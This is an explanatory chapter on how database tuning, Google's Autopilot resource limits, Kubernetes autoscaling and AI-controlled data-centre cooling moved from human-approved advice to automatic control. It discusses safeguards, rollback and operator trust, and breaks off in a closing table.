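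## Database tuning, from advice to automatic change

Database makers have been moving from advice towards automatic change since the late 1990s, and have got much further with some parts of the job than others. A database stores a company's records in tables, such as the online shop's customers and orders. Its operator is a database administrator, whose tuning work mostly involves memory, indexes and query plans.

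A database answers a request much faster from memory than from disk, so it keeps recently used data in areas of memory called buffer pools. It also needs memory for sorting results and tracking locked records. Memory is limited, so the administrator has to decide how much each area gets.

An index is a sorted list of the values in one or more columns of a table, with the location of each row. With an index on customer number, the shop's database can find one customer's orders without reading the whole orders table. A query plan is the series of steps the database follows to answer a request, including which indexes it uses. A component called the optimiser estimates how much work each of several plans would take and picks the one with the lowest estimate.

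A wrong index does harm because the database must update it whenever somebody adds or changes a row, even if no query uses it. It also takes up disk space and gives the optimiser more plans to consider. Chakkappen, Kunjibettu and colleagues measured the harm and benefit of indexes on one benchmark in *Automatic Indexing in Oracle* (2025). Without optional indexes, the database completed about 46 transactions a second. When it had to maintain new indexes that its queries did not use, the rate fell to about 44. When the queries could use those indexes, the rate rose to 689.

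Automatic indexing can do much more harm to workloads that mainly write data. In another of their tests, one statement that changed data took 76 seconds of processor time before automatic indexing and 155 seconds after. The slowdown disappeared once the software accounted for the work of maintaining indexes.

### DB2's advisers

IBM added an Index Advisor to its DB2 database in 1999, two years before Horn's manifesto. *A DB2 That Manages Itself?* (Lohman, 2004) describes how administrators had worked until then, mainly by trial and error. They created an index, which made the system sort the entire table, then gathered statistics on it, checked whether queries ran faster, and started again if they did not.

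The advisor replaced most of these trials with estimates from DB2's own optimiser. For each query Q in a sample of the database's work, the optimiser estimated the cost with the existing indexes, E(Q), and the cost if it could have any index it wanted, U(Q). The benefit was the difference:

B(Q) = E(Q) − U(Q).

The advisor credited this benefit to every index the query would use and added up each index's credits over all the queries. It then ranked the indexes by benefit per byte and accepted them in order until they filled the disk space the administrator had allowed. Finally, it tried swapping some accepted indexes for rejected ones.

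Suppose the online shop allows 10 gigabytes, and the advisor is considering three hypothetical indexes:

| Index | Total benefit | Size | Benefit per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products by category | 400 | 1 GB | 400 |
| Orders by customer | 900 | 3 GB | 300 |
| Orders by date | 1,200 | 8 GB | 150 |

The ranking selects the first two indexes, with a benefit of 1,300, because adding the third would take the total to 12 gigabytes. The last step replaces the customer index with the date index, which raises the benefit to 1,600 and uses 9 gigabytes in total.

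The ranking treats disk space as the only drawback of an index. It therefore penalises an index on the orders table, which changes every second, no more than one of the same size on a table of postcodes. An administrator who knows how often each table changes has good reason to reject some of the advice.

Using the optimiser in this way had a practical advantage, because it might have ignored indexes recommended by a separate model after they were built, which would have confused customers. Industrial index tuners, including Microsoft's, still rely on the same kind of "what-if" estimate, according to *Evaluating the Practical Effectiveness of LLM-Driven Index Tuning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

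IBM's next adviser, the Configuration Advisor, dealt with settings. DB2 had almost 150 configuration parameters, and users did not know which values to choose or how the parameters affected one another. The adviser set about 36 of them from the answers to seven questions, such as how much of the machine's memory the database could use and whether it mostly handled short transactions or complex queries. It turned the answers into settings using equations that performance experts had supplied.

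IBM compared the advisor's settings with those of human experts. Telford showed the comparison for two transaction-processing workloads and two customers, with the administrator's own tuning as 100 per cent. Lohman called the results on an industry-standard benchmark "surprising". Benchmarks are a favourable test for this kind of software because their workload hardly changes. In *Making DB2 Products Self-Managing* (2006), Lightstone, Lohman and colleagues warned that success on benchmarks was not enough, since customers' systems were far more complex and variable.

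In 2004, IBM was about to extend the Index Advisor into a Design Advisor, which could also recommend how to store summaries of tables and how to divide tables among several machines. Lohman reported a 22 per cent speedup from the arrangement the Design Advisor found for one customer's database, which had 50 queries and 500 possible ways of dividing the tables. Another tool, the Health Center, sent alerts by e-mail or pager, suggested remedies and could carry one out on request.

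IBM's slogan for the project was "Free the DBA!", but administrators still made the final decision on whether to follow the advisers' recommendations. Lohman wanted administrators to come to trust the tools first, and described complete automation as the longer-term goal.

### Statistics and memory

Administrators often neglected to collect statistics about the data, and DB2 began to do this without their approval. The optimiser needs up-to-date statistics, and users had to run a program called RUNSTATS to collect them. New users often did not know it existed, and their queries ran slowly because the optimiser had old statistics or none.

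An optimiser that treats columns as unrelated can misjudge how many rows a query will return, even when its statistics are fresh. Suppose 10 per cent of the cars in a table are Hondas and 2 per cent are Accords. The optimiser multiplies the two and estimates that 0.2 per cent of the rows are Honda Accords, but every Accord is a Honda, so the right answer is 2 per cent. Because the estimate is ten times too low, the optimiser may choose a plan that works well only when there are few matching rows.

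IBM's researchers built a component that counted the rows each step of a query produced and compared the counts with the optimiser's estimates. Large differences showed which statistics DB2 needed, including statistics on groups of related columns. DB2 then collected them in the background, slowing down when users needed the machine. Administrators no longer had to reserve time for the job, and collecting statistics by mistake did little damage because it changed no data.

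Memory tuning took longer to automate. Administrators originally had to restart DB2 for a new memory setting to take effect, so no control loop could adjust memory while the database was in use. In 2002, IBM made it possible to change many parameters without a restart. The Configuration Advisor could then recommend values, and the developers learned from experience with it which parameters mattered most.

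The Self-Tuning Memory Manager followed in DB2 9, released in July 2006, at the start of the period when Ganek had expected adaptive functions to become common. It measures how often DB2 finds the data it needs already in a buffer pool, and moves memory to where it will improve performance more. The shop's database might use most of its memory for product pages during the day and some of it for sorting sales reports at night. According to IBM's documentation, DB2 10.5 can also tune the memory used for locks and stored query plans.

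While preparing DB2 9, IBM drew on several hundred customers, consultants and employees to review the self-managing features its customers already had. Lightstone and colleagues reported that people used a feature they had to start themselves one-twentieth as often as one that was on by default. The ratio came from a survey and is probably rough, but the explanation is convincing: the average user did not know the advanced features existed.

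Skilled administrators knew about the self-managing features but needed them least. Consultants to small companies valued several features that consultants to large enterprises found of little use. Lightstone and colleagues concluded that experts would gain most from software that did frequent, continuous chores, which people cannot keep up with by hand, and less from tools that gave advice or automated one-off tasks. By that reasoning, experts would benefit more from automatic memory tuning than from automatic index tuning, because the best memory setting may change several times a day.

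Customers also wanted to see what the automation was doing and why. Many managers of database administrators avoided buying automation that they could not turn off. Lightstone and colleagues therefore recommended turning automation features on by default and letting customers switch them off. They also thought software should never undo an administrator's deliberate choice, because a person can see the whole system and may have a reason no single component can detect. To follow that rule, the software has to record whether a person or a program made each change.

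IBM's developers were cautious about changing how DB2 behaved because existing customers were very sensitive to any loss of speed. In version 8.2, users still had to enable most of the features by hand.

### Automatic indexes in Azure

Microsoft went further with indexes. It runs Azure SQL Database as a cloud service, so it can learn from a very large number of databases. Das, Grbic and colleagues reported in *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (2019) that the service recommended indexes for every database and implemented them automatically for "a large fraction". They wrote that it had significantly improved the performance of hundreds of thousands of databases. That figure does not show how often the service had to undo its own changes.

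Microsoft's *Automatic tuning overview*, part of the product's documentation, gives the details of the process:

1. **Find candidates.** The service monitors queries and looks for indexes that might speed them up. It makes no recommendation for tables larger than 10 gigabytes, or for an index that would fill more than 90 per cent of the database's permitted space.
2. **Recommend or implement.** If automatic creation is off, the recommendation waits for an operator. If it is on, the service goes ahead.
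3. **Create the index.** The service waits for a quiet period. Once it has started, it does not pause or cancel the work, even if traffic unexpectedly rises.
4. **Compare performance before and after.** This takes from 30 minutes to 72 hours, depending on how often the relevant queries run.
5. **Keep or revert.** The service removes the index if it finds no significant improvement, and does so immediately if performance gets worse.

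When an operator approves each recommendation, the protection depends on how the change is applied. Pressing the Apply button in Azure's web portal starts the full process, including the comparison and any rollback. Running the recommended command by hand includes neither, as *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018) also pointed out to administrators. On Sheridan's scale, pressing Apply is level 5 and running the command by hand is level 4, so the lower level of automation is riskier here unless the operator measures the result.

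With automatic index creation on, the service is closer to level 8 than to level 7, because it records its changes but operators have to look them up or set up their own e-mail notifications. Azure keeps the history for 21 days. Unless the company has exported it, an operator who traces a problem to a month-old index may find no record of why the service created it.

A case described by the database support company Virtual-DBA shows the value and limits of rollback. Azure created an index, detected that the queries it affected were using 108 per cent more resources, and automatically removed the index. The load on the whole database had risen by only 3.9 per cent, so those queries had probably accounted for less than a twentieth of the work beforehand. Azure's reports did not identify the query responsible. A person had to search the database's own records to discover that the index had slowed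 frequent bulk inserts, which add many rows at once.

Azure has two other automatic options. One drops duplicate indexes and indexes that no query has used for 90 days, but never one that enforces a rule such as "no two customers may have the same number". An index that the shop needs only for its annual accounts could look unused for most of the year. In the more expensive service tiers, this option drops only duplicates.

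The other option corrects query plans. When the optimiser switches to a slower plan, the service detects the slowdown and makes the database go back to the last plan that worked well.

Microsoft's *Automatic tuning will be a new default* (November 2017) announced that automatic tuning had been shown to work and would be on by default from 15 January 2018. Microsoft would introduce the change gradually, give each customer two weeks' notice and keep any settings the customer had already chosen. The rollout would include index management.

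Microsoft then partly reversed course. Its *New Azure SQL Database automatic tuning default settings* (2020) announced that from March 2020 plan correction would be on by default, while creating and dropping indexes would be off. The only reason given in the notice was "optimal database performance". Microsoft's documentation still lists these defaults for Azure SQL Database. Index tuning is therefore advisory automation for most new customers unless they choose otherwise, although the software has been able to carry out the whole process automatically for years.

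### Oracle's hidden indexes

Oracle introduced automatic indexing in version 19c of its database and also offers it in its Autonomous Database, a cloud service. Administrators can set the software to implement its recommendations or only report them. In both modes, the software evaluates an index before any customer's query can use it.

A background task typically runs every 15 minutes. It records which columns queries search on and creates candidate indexes that exist only as descriptions, so they take up no space and need no updating. The task then checks whether the optimiser would use each candidate. If so, the database builds the index but hides it from users' queries. The task then runs past queries with the hidden index, stops any that take much longer than before, and compares the processor time and the amount of data read.

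This testing takes place on the live database. Chakkappen and colleagues rejected testing on a copy because a copy of a large database is expensive, and because people who test on one usually replay only a selection of queries. If they leave out the statements that write data, they miss the main cost of an index. The task cannot safely repeat those writes on the live database either, so it estimates their cost. In simplified form, Oracle accepts an index for a query only if

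n × (t₁ − t₂) > w × m,

where n is the number of times the query runs each day, t₁ and t₂ are its processor times without and with the index, w is the number of row changes a day, and m is the cost of updating the index for each change. Reads from storage have to pass a similar test.

Suppose a query in the online shop runs 10,000 times a day, and an index would cut its time from 20 milliseconds to 2, saving 180 seconds a day. If updating the index takes 0.05 milliseconds per change to the table, a million changes a day would add 50 seconds, and the index is worthwhile. Five million changes would add 250 seconds, and Oracle would reject the index. DB2's ranking by size would have treated the two cases alike.

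Azure and Oracle also respond differently to an index that helps some queries and slows others:

| | Azure SQL Database | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| When it measures the effect | After users' queries can use the index | While the index is still hidden from them |
| If performance gets worse | Removes the index | Makes the slower query keep its old plan, and lets other queries use the index |
| How long it waits before treating an index as unused | 90 days | A period that users can set |
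| Tables it leaves out | Those over 10 GB | Very small tables and those with very heavy changes |

Oracle keeps a record of past statements for 373 days so that it does not drop an index needed only for the year-end accounts.

The feature improved on manual tuning in a test by Chakkappen and colleagues. They used a typical workload from NetSuite, business software for which developers had created about 3,600 indexes by hand over many years. The task proposed 259 more, of which 59 passed its tests, and performance improved by 15 per cent. It also found that the workload used only 19 per cent of the manual indexes, while the rest took up 60 per cent of all index space. Some of the unused indexes had been created for other NetSuite customers with different data, so an administrator would still want to check that the test had covered everything this customer does.

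After 12 manual indexes were removed from the benchmark of short transactions, the software created four of its own. These gave more transactions per second than the original set, with the largest gain when most of the work was writing data. On an internal e-mail system with no manual indexes except those that enforced rules, the software took about 35 minutes to bring processor use down to the level of the hand-tuned version. For a data warehouse with heavy loading of new data, it evaluated 180 indexes and built none.

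Oracle ran these tests itself and, citing confidentiality, did not publish measurements from customers who had turned the feature on. Some of these customers had enabled it by default, and others were introducing it in phases. Still, the comparison with NetSuite's indexes is demanding, because specialists had already tuned those indexes.

### A scale for databases

Carnegie Mellon researchers proposed a scale of database autonomy from 0 to 5 in *Make Your Database System Dream of Electric Sheep* (Pavlo, Butrovich and colleagues, 2021). The table includes their examples.

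| Level | What the database does | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Manual | Only what people tell it to do | All the tuning | None given |
| 1. Assistant | Recommends improvements to some parts | Choose which to apply and when, then monitor the results | Index and configuration advisers |
| 2. Mixed | Shares control of some parts with people | Select some changes, and avoid conflicts with the software | A DB2 prototype from 2008 |
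| 3. Local | Lets each part adapt by itself, without coordination or long-term planning | Turn the automation of each part on or off | DB2's memory, Azure's indexes, Oracle's Autonomous Database |
| 4. Directed | Manages all its parts, and asks for help when it needs it | Give high-level direction, such as warning of a surge in traffic | None given |
| 5. Self-driving | Coordinates everything, plans for future work and explains its decisions | Choose the objective and limits such as cost | None given |

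Pavlo and colleagues put Oracle's Autonomous Database at level 3, although its name suggests level 5. Customers had to specify whether their application was mainly for transactions or for analysis. The service then used Oracle's existing tuning tools, each working in isolation, so customers were still responsible for anything that required planning across the whole system.

Between levels 1 and 3, a database gains the authority to make changes itself. Higher levels mostly broaden the scope of those changes and coordinate them. At level 3, the memory manager might enlarge a buffer pool to speed up a slow report just as the indexing software builds an index that makes the extra memory unnecessary. A level 5 database would compare the two remedies and choose one.

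Adding more automatic components does not necessarily bring a database closer to level 5. One of the researchers' design rules is that a self-driving database should have no separately managed parts, because a central planner has to know about every change. By that rule, DB2's memory manager would be an obstacle at level 5, even though it was a success at level 3. The researchers' experimental system, NoisePage, instead forecasts upcoming queries, predicts the effect of each possible change and then plans a sequence of changes.

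Pavlo and Chaudhuri (2018) said in a presentation, *Database and Data Analytic Systems*, that truly autonomous databases were achievable within a decade. Three years later, Pavlo and colleagues said full autonomy was still years away.

The products of 2025 and 2026 probably still belong at level 3 at most. Oracle has connected some of the parts, since its indexing task relies on the software that manages query plans, but the task evaluates indexes using past queries and does not plan for future ones. Azure SQL Database can run at level 3 for indexes, but by default it runs at level 1 for indexes and level 3 for query plans. A single level for the whole product would hide that difference, much as IBM's single level hid the differences between tasks in a company that automated only some of them.

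Makers of tools for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, have started to assign autonomy levels to each task separately. *Self-driving Postgres* (2025), a vendor's plan, adapts the six levels used for driverless cars to grade each area of database operations. At level 1, the software makes recommendations that an administrator carries out, and at level 3 it acts by itself within set boundaries. The plan describes the vendor's goals, so it is not evidence of what customers run.

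### Why memory went first

Software can test a memory setting more easily than an index. It moves a little memory from one area to another, checks within minutes whether the database finds more of its data in memory, and moves it back if not. The database has to read and sort a whole table to build a trial index, and Azure may then need three days to evaluate the result. Reversing a mistaken deletion requires rebuilding the index.

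The effects of an index are also harder to measure. An index may speed up customers' order searches during the day but slow down a program that loads data at night. It may matter on only one day of the year. Memory also involves trade-offs, but within a fixed total, whereas each new index takes up more storage and adds work to every later change to the data.

Buffer pools and indexes also differ in ownership. Few people outside the database team care how large a buffer pool is at a given moment, but indexes are part of the database's design, which many developers keep in files alongside their application's code. If the tuning service drops an index that is still in those files, the next software release may create it again. For this reason, webdevkb's *Azure SQL automatic tuning*, an unsigned guide for developers, recommends leaving automatic index changes off in live systems. Developers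 can still read the service's recommendations and add the useful indexes to their own files.

Plan correction fits the same explanation. Like indexing, it concerns queries, but Microsoft leaves it on by default. It returns a query to a plan that has already worked on that database, without changing the tables and indexes the developers designed.

Automatic indexing is possible despite these obstacles, as Oracle's tests show. Microsoft also creates indexes by default in one service, the SQL database in its Fabric data platform. This may be easier in a newer product, where customers have not yet built their procedures around choosing indexes themselves.

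## Computing resources and cooling in Google's data centres

Databases tuned their own memory early because software can test a memory setting within minutes and change it back. Google automated the same kind of decision across whole data centres with Autopilot, which sets how much memory and processor time each program may use. Google also automated decisions about how to run the plant that cools the buildings. For both tasks, it also had software that only made recommendations.

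### How Autopilot sets a limit

Google's data centres consist of clusters, typically of about 10,000 machines, and a scheduler named Borg decides which machine runs what. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) explains that a job is a service, such as a file system, made up of one or more tasks, which are usually identical copies of a program. Each task has limits on memory and processor use, which stop it from taking resources that other tasks on the same machine need. Borg may slow down a task that reaches its processor limit and may kill one that exceeds its memory limit, an event engineers call an out-of-memory error.

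People who set limits by hand tend to ask for too much. Google charges its teams for what they reserve, but most teams would rather pay for idle memory than have users' requests fail. The unused part of a limit is called slack, so a task that uses 4 gigabytes of a 10-gigabyte limit has 60 per cent slack.

Autopilot works out limits from past use. Google's monitoring system measures each task about once a second and summarises the results in five-minute windows. For memory it keeps only the peak in each window, since a brief excess is enough to kill a task. Autopilot's simpler method gives recent windows more weight than old ones:

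w = 2^(−τ/h),

where τ is the age of the window and h is the half-life, 48 hours for memory and 12 for processor use. A window from two days ago therefore counts half as much as a current one for memory, but only a sixteenth as much for processor use.

Autopilot then sets the processor limit according to the type of job. Batch jobs, which process data without a strict deadline, get a limit equal to their average use. Jobs that answer users' requests get a limit that covers 90 or 95 per cent of the work. Suppose one of these jobs uses one unit of processor capacity for nine minutes and ten units for one minute. A limit of one unit would be enough 90 per cent of the time, but nine of the 19 units of work would exceed it. Autopilot weights each minute by its load, so it sets the limit at ten.

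Memory limits are more generous. Most large jobs get the 98th percentile of weighted use, and small ones get their recent peak. Autopilot adds a safety margin of 10 to 15 per cent, less for large limits, and then applies the highest recommendation of the past hour, so limits rise quickly but fall slowly.

A more elaborate method, based on machine learning, chooses the half-life and the safety margin separately for each job. It runs many small models side by side. In simplified form, each one looks for the limit L with the lowest cost:

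cost(L) = a × (samples above L) + b × (samples below L) + c × (1 if L is a change, otherwise 0).

The weights a, b and c reflect the harm from running short, the cost of idle machines and the disruption of a new limit. A new limit can be disruptive because a task with a higher limit may no longer fit on its machine, and Borg then has to move that task or another one. For each job, Autopilot uses the model that would have done best on that job's history. It can score limits it never applied because it has a record of how much memory the job used. Rzadca and colleagues kept the models simple so that job owners could understand Autopilot's choices.

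### Less waste and fewer failures

Rzadca and colleagues compared 5,000 jobs under each of four arrangements. Under a hard memory limit, Borg kills a task as soon as it exceeds the limit. Under a soft limit, Borg kills such a task only when the machine runs short of memory. The last column counts the days on which a job lost at least five tasks or a seventh of its tasks, whichever was more.

| Who sets the memory limit | Average slack | Out-of-memory errors per task per day | Days with serious failures |
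|---|---|---|---|
| People, hard limit | 60% | 0.069 | 807 |
| People, soft limit | 46% | 0.019 | 994 |
| Autopilot, simpler method | 31% | 0.002 | 131 |
| Autopilot, machine learning | 23% | 0.013 | 98 |

The machine-learning method caused more errors than the simpler one but fewer serious failures. It saves more memory by occasionally letting a task fail in jobs that can continue with their remaining tasks.

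The groups were not random samples of similar jobs. Some owners may have kept manual limits because Autopilot had trouble with their jobs, and Google could not randomly assign large production jobs to Autopilot because their owners had to agree. The 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot in the same month provide better evidence. Their average slack fell from 75 per cent the month before to 20 per cent the month after. Their unused memory fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162, and the number of days on which a job had an out-of-memory error fell from 348 to 48.

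Part of that improvement in reliability may come from the change in the kind of limit, since nearly all 500 jobs had hard limits before the switch and Autopilot gives every job a soft one. But the jobs in the table with soft limits set by people still had far more serious failures than Autopilot's, so the kind of limit is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Autopilot also adjusts limits far more often than people do. In one month, the owners of 10,000 manually managed jobs made 334 changes in total. Autopilot made a few hundred times as many changes per job, although on about 70 per cent of days it did not change a job's limits.

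By 2020, jobs under Autopilot accounted for over 48 per cent of the resources Google's fleet used.

### How Google's teams came to use it

Some teams kept setting their own limits despite Autopilot's good results. Google therefore ran Autopilot in simulation for jobs it did not control, and the standard monitoring dashboard showed job owners the limits it would have set. Owners could see how Autopilot would have responded to a busy Monday or a new release before they let it take control.

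One dashboard record shows a release with a memory leak, a fault that makes a program keep taking memory without releasing it. At about 17:30, tasks began to die and the monitoring system paged the engineers on call, who did not manage to raise the memory limit until 19:30. Rzadca and colleagues thought that Autopilot would probably have raised it in time, giving the engineers more time to find the leak and roll back the release. Autopilot might also have hidden the leak, as Bainbridge warned, by delaying the page, which was triggered only by tasks dying. A team that lets Autopilot set its limits needs another alarm for leaks, such as one that goes off when a limit keeps rising while traffic stays flat.

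Google then made Autopilot the default for all new jobs and for existing small jobs, whose combined limits came to no more than about ten machines. The company told job owners well in advance and let them opt out. Rzadca and colleagues reported practically no backlash. Larger existing jobs switched to Autopilot only when their owners agreed.

Some teams had already spent years refining their own scaling software. Google let them use custom recommenders, in which the team supplies the calculation and Autopilot applies the result. For example, the load on a file server depends mostly on the total size of the files it manages, which is a better guide to its needs than past processor use. Within three months, custom recommenders managed 13 per cent of the fleet's resources.

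Google's engineers introduced new recommenders cautiously. They first tested each one by replaying past data, then ran it in production, logging its advice without applying it. Next they let it set limits for a small fraction of users in one cluster. If it did well, they rolled it out one cluster at a time, several hours apart, and could reverse the change.

Job owners still make several decisions. They can set upper and lower bounds, say how well the job tolerates out-of-memory errors, and reserve capacity to take over the load of a copy in another cluster. Autopilot can also change the number of tasks in a job, but this needs more guidance from the owner, who must set at least a target for average processor use and can choose how long Autopilot waits before removing tasks when traffic falls. The wait is two days for about 40 per cent of jobs and three days for about 35 per cent.

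Autopilot does not normally try to meet a target for response time. Owners are still responsible for whether the service is fast enough, which Rzadca and colleagues considered an advantage because it separates problems in the job from problems in the infrastructure. On IBM's scale, Autopilot acts by itself as an Adaptive system does, but people remain responsible for the SLA.

The savings in labour are harder to measure than those in memory. Rzadca and colleagues assumed that one manual change takes 30 minutes, including review and monitoring, so the 334 changes would have taken 167 hours, or about a month of one person's work. Individual teams reported larger effects. One team's out-of-memory errors fell from roughly 2,000 a day to almost none, and another's on-call pages fell from three a week to less than one. Tighter limits also exposed faults that spare memory had hidden. When one job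 began to fail after moving to Autopilot, its team blamed the new limits for weeks before finding a rare bug in its own program.

### The Kubernetes version

Kubernetes, which runs applications in units called pods, has a tool for the same task. Its Vertical Pod Autoscaler (VPA) adjusts how much memory and processor capacity each pod requests. Autopilot's simpler method directly inspired the VPA's, according to Rzadca and colleagues. Operators choose how far the tool may go, from the modes that Kubernetes' *Vertical Pod Autoscaling* lists in its documentation, last revised in May 2026:

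| Mode | What the VPA does |
|---|---|
| Off | Calculates recommendations and stores them for an operator to read |
| Initial | Sets the values for new pods and leaves running ones alone |
| Recreate | Shuts down a running pod whose values are badly out of date, so that its replacement starts with new ones |
| InPlaceOrRecreate | Tries to change the running pod, and replaces it if that fails |
| InPlace (an early test version) | Changes the running pod, or waits and tries again, but never shuts it down |

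Kubernetes advises against using an older mode, Auto, which now does the same as Recreate. Off is advisory automation. The other modes are closed-loop, though Initial acts only when a pod starts. Operators can set a minimum and a maximum for the recommendations.

Few companies seem to use the VPA in any mode. Cloud Native Now's *Datadog Report Details Increased Adoption of Containers*, a news story about research by the monitoring company Datadog, put the share at less than 1 per cent. Datadog's 2025 *State of Containers and Serverless* has no newer figure for the VPA, but found that more than 64 per cent of organisations with Kubernetes used its horizontal autoscaler, which changes the number of pods instead of their size. The VPA figure may miss some use of vertical autoscaling, because Google's commercial Kubernetes service has a separate implementation, which Google Cloud's *Vertical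 Pod autoscaling* describes as on by default in a type of cluster also called Autopilot.

Companies have room to save despite the low figure. In Datadog's 2025 data, most workloads used less than half the memory and less than a quarter of the processor capacity they requested. One practical obstacle is that operators have to install the VPA separately, while the horizontal autoscaler comes with Kubernetes. For years, the VPA also had to replace a running pod to change its resources, which is awkward for an application that starts slowly. According to Gardener's *in place resource updates*, the VPA's in-place changes became generally available in version 1.6.0, and Kubernetes 1.33 supports them without special configuration.

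The VPA also does little for short jobs. Datadog found that almost two thirds of Kubernetes containers, the packages in which applications run, last less than ten minutes. Many finish before the VPA can replace them, and Datadog suggested that operators apply the VPA's recommendations by hand before the next run.

Distrust is probably a further reason. CloudBolt's *The Kubernetes Automation Trust Gap No One Talks About* (2026) reports a survey of 321 practitioners at companies with at least 1,000 employees. In it, 71 per cent said that a person must review software's recommendations to reduce a live application's memory or processor capacity, and 27 per cent let software apply such changes within set limits. Yet 59 per cent released new code to live systems without manual approval.

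The respondents' comments suggest why they treat the two differently. Engineers know what changed in a release and can usually trace and reverse it, but a cut in memory may look safe for weeks and then cause a failure in a rare burst of traffic. An Autopilot team can keep running if it loses a few tasks in such a burst, but a company with two pods may lose half its service. When CloudBolt asked what would most increase trust, 48 per cent of the 173 who answered wanted to see more of what the software was doing, as Google's dashboard allows. About a quarter chose limits on its actions, and 23 per cent chose rollback.

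CloudBolt sells software that resizes Kubernetes workloads, and its survey question about recommendations covered only reductions, which are riskier than increases. The survey may still understate the caution of on-call engineers. Of those who gave their role, 44 per cent were directors or vice presidents of engineering, and only 25 per cent worked in platform or reliability teams, where trust was lower. Even so, 69 per cent of respondents said that manual resizing stops being practical before 250 changes a day.

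### Cooling, from recommendation to control

A data centre's cooling plant carries heat away from the servers in water and releases it outdoors. Cooling towers do this by evaporation, and chillers, which work like large refrigerators, provide the remaining cooling. Operators choose how many machines to run and their setpoints, which are the target temperatures and flows for each machine. These choices interact because running the towers harder uses more electricity there but can save more in the chillers.

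Work on the problem began as a side project of Jim Gao, a data centre engineer, according to Google's *Better data centers through machine learning*. The usual measure of efficiency is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy a building uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so a perfect building would have a PUE of 1.

*DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (Evans and Gao, July 2016) described a system that gave recommendations for cooling. Researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had trained neural networks on records from thousands of sensors to predict PUE. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not take the plant outside its operating limits. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

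In tests at a live data centre, the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40 per cent, which reduced the building's total non-computing energy use by 15 per cent. For example, a building with 10 megawatts of computing equipment and a PUE of 1.12 uses another 1.2 megawatts for cooling and other overhead. Cutting that overhead by 15 per cent saves 0.18 megawatts, or 1.6 per cent of the building's electricity. This saving is worthwhile in a large data centre, but much smaller than the 40 per cent figure might suggest.

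Two years later, Google let the software control the plant. Gamble and Gao (2018) wrote in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators prompted the change. The operators had learned from the software's recommendations, for instance that spreading the cooling load over more machines was better, but found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

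The new system repeats a cycle every five minutes:

1. It collects readings from thousands of sensors and sends them to software in the cloud.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards actions that would break a safety limit or whose effects it cannot predict with confidence, then picks the one with the lowest expected energy use.
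4. The data centre's own control system checks that choice against a separate set of limits and carries it out.

A cycle of five minutes means 288 decisions a day. No operator could review that many with care and do much else.

The double check in steps 3 and 4 keeps a fault in the cloud software from reaching the machinery unexamined. Operators wrote the limits for the first check and control the boundaries of the second. Google also monitors the system continuously for violations, and if one occurs, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state. The plant keeps its older rule-based controls as a backup and switches to them gradually to avoid sudden changes in the machinery. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands override the software's, but these safeguards do not ensure that operators will notice when they need to intervene.

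At launch, the system used 12 per cent less energy per unit of cooling than the plant had historically. After nine months the saving was about 30 per cent, which Gamble and Gao credited to an increase in training data from about 12 million examples to over 80 million. The savings were measured against past performance, not against similar data centres under the old controls, so other changes at the sites may have contributed.

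The 40 per cent saving came from tests at one data centre, while the 30 per cent in 2018 was an average over several and was based on a different measure. Google had also confined the automatic system to a narrower operating range for safety, accepting smaller savings. The lower figure therefore does not show that people ran the plant better.

### Cooling outside Google

DeepMind and Google later tried a similar method in buildings they did not run, with the cooling company Trane. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give a fuller account of how such a controller chooses. Reinforcement learning means learning from the results of one's own actions. Every five minutes, the software considered about 100,000 possible combinations of settings. It predicted the energy use of each one, E, and the uncertainty of that prediction,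 s. After discarding combinations likely to break a limit, it normally chose the one with the lowest

E + αs,

where α sets how heavily uncertainty counts. Suppose α is 1, one setting has a predicted use of 500 kilowatts with an uncertainty of 40, and another has 510 with an uncertainty of 5. Their scores are 540 and 515, so the software picks the second, more predictable setting. Occasionally it subtracts the uncertainty instead. The scores are then 460 and 505, which favours the first setting and gives the software a chance to learn what that setting really does.

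The researchers let the software and Trane's rule-based controls run each plant on alternate days for three months. They ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. This was a better test than Google's comparison with its own past. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the software saved 9 per cent at a university and 13 per cent in a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Engineers had tuned Trane's controls beforehand, so the saving over an ordinary plant might be larger. The software saved least in hot weather and at high demand, when the machines were already near full capacity and there was little room to adjust them.

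The buildings were harder to control than Google's data centres, where demand for cooling is fairly steady. In the buildings, demand changed as people came and went, and the software had to coordinate several chillers. Temperature readings drifted from the true values, then jumped when somebody recalibrated the sensors. A month of operation produced only about 10,000 training examples.

People had to do a lot of work to write down the software's limits, 59 on its actions and 24 on their results. Building managers could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every rule in mathematical form. Some of their rules conflicted, so that no action satisfied them all, and managers and engineers had to work out which ones were necessary.

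Luo and colleagues reported two experiments, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also treats as field tests, not evidence of lasting, widespread use. The survey does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to that system.

There is little evidence about Google's current practice. *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports that Google's average PUE for 2025 was 1.09, against an industry average of 1.54. It does not mention AI control of cooling, and Google's low PUE has other causes, including the design of its buildings, so the figure cannot show how many sites still use the 2018 system.

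Other operators remain wary of AI. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) noted that the industry still cites Google's 40 per cent saving as its best-known benchmark, but cautioned that such savings may be a poor guide to what other sites could achieve. The institute's 2025 survey found that most operators would trust properly trained AI to analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms, but not to decide equipment settings. A year later, the share who thought AI improved efficiency had fallen from 58 to 52 per cent, and only 40 per cent thought it reduced human error, according to Techstrong IT.

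### Where the two systems stand on the four stages

The table places each system on the four stages of automation. The numbers in the third row are Sheridan's levels.

| Stage | Autopilot in simulation | Autopilot in control | Cooling in 2016 | Cooling in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Analysing it | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
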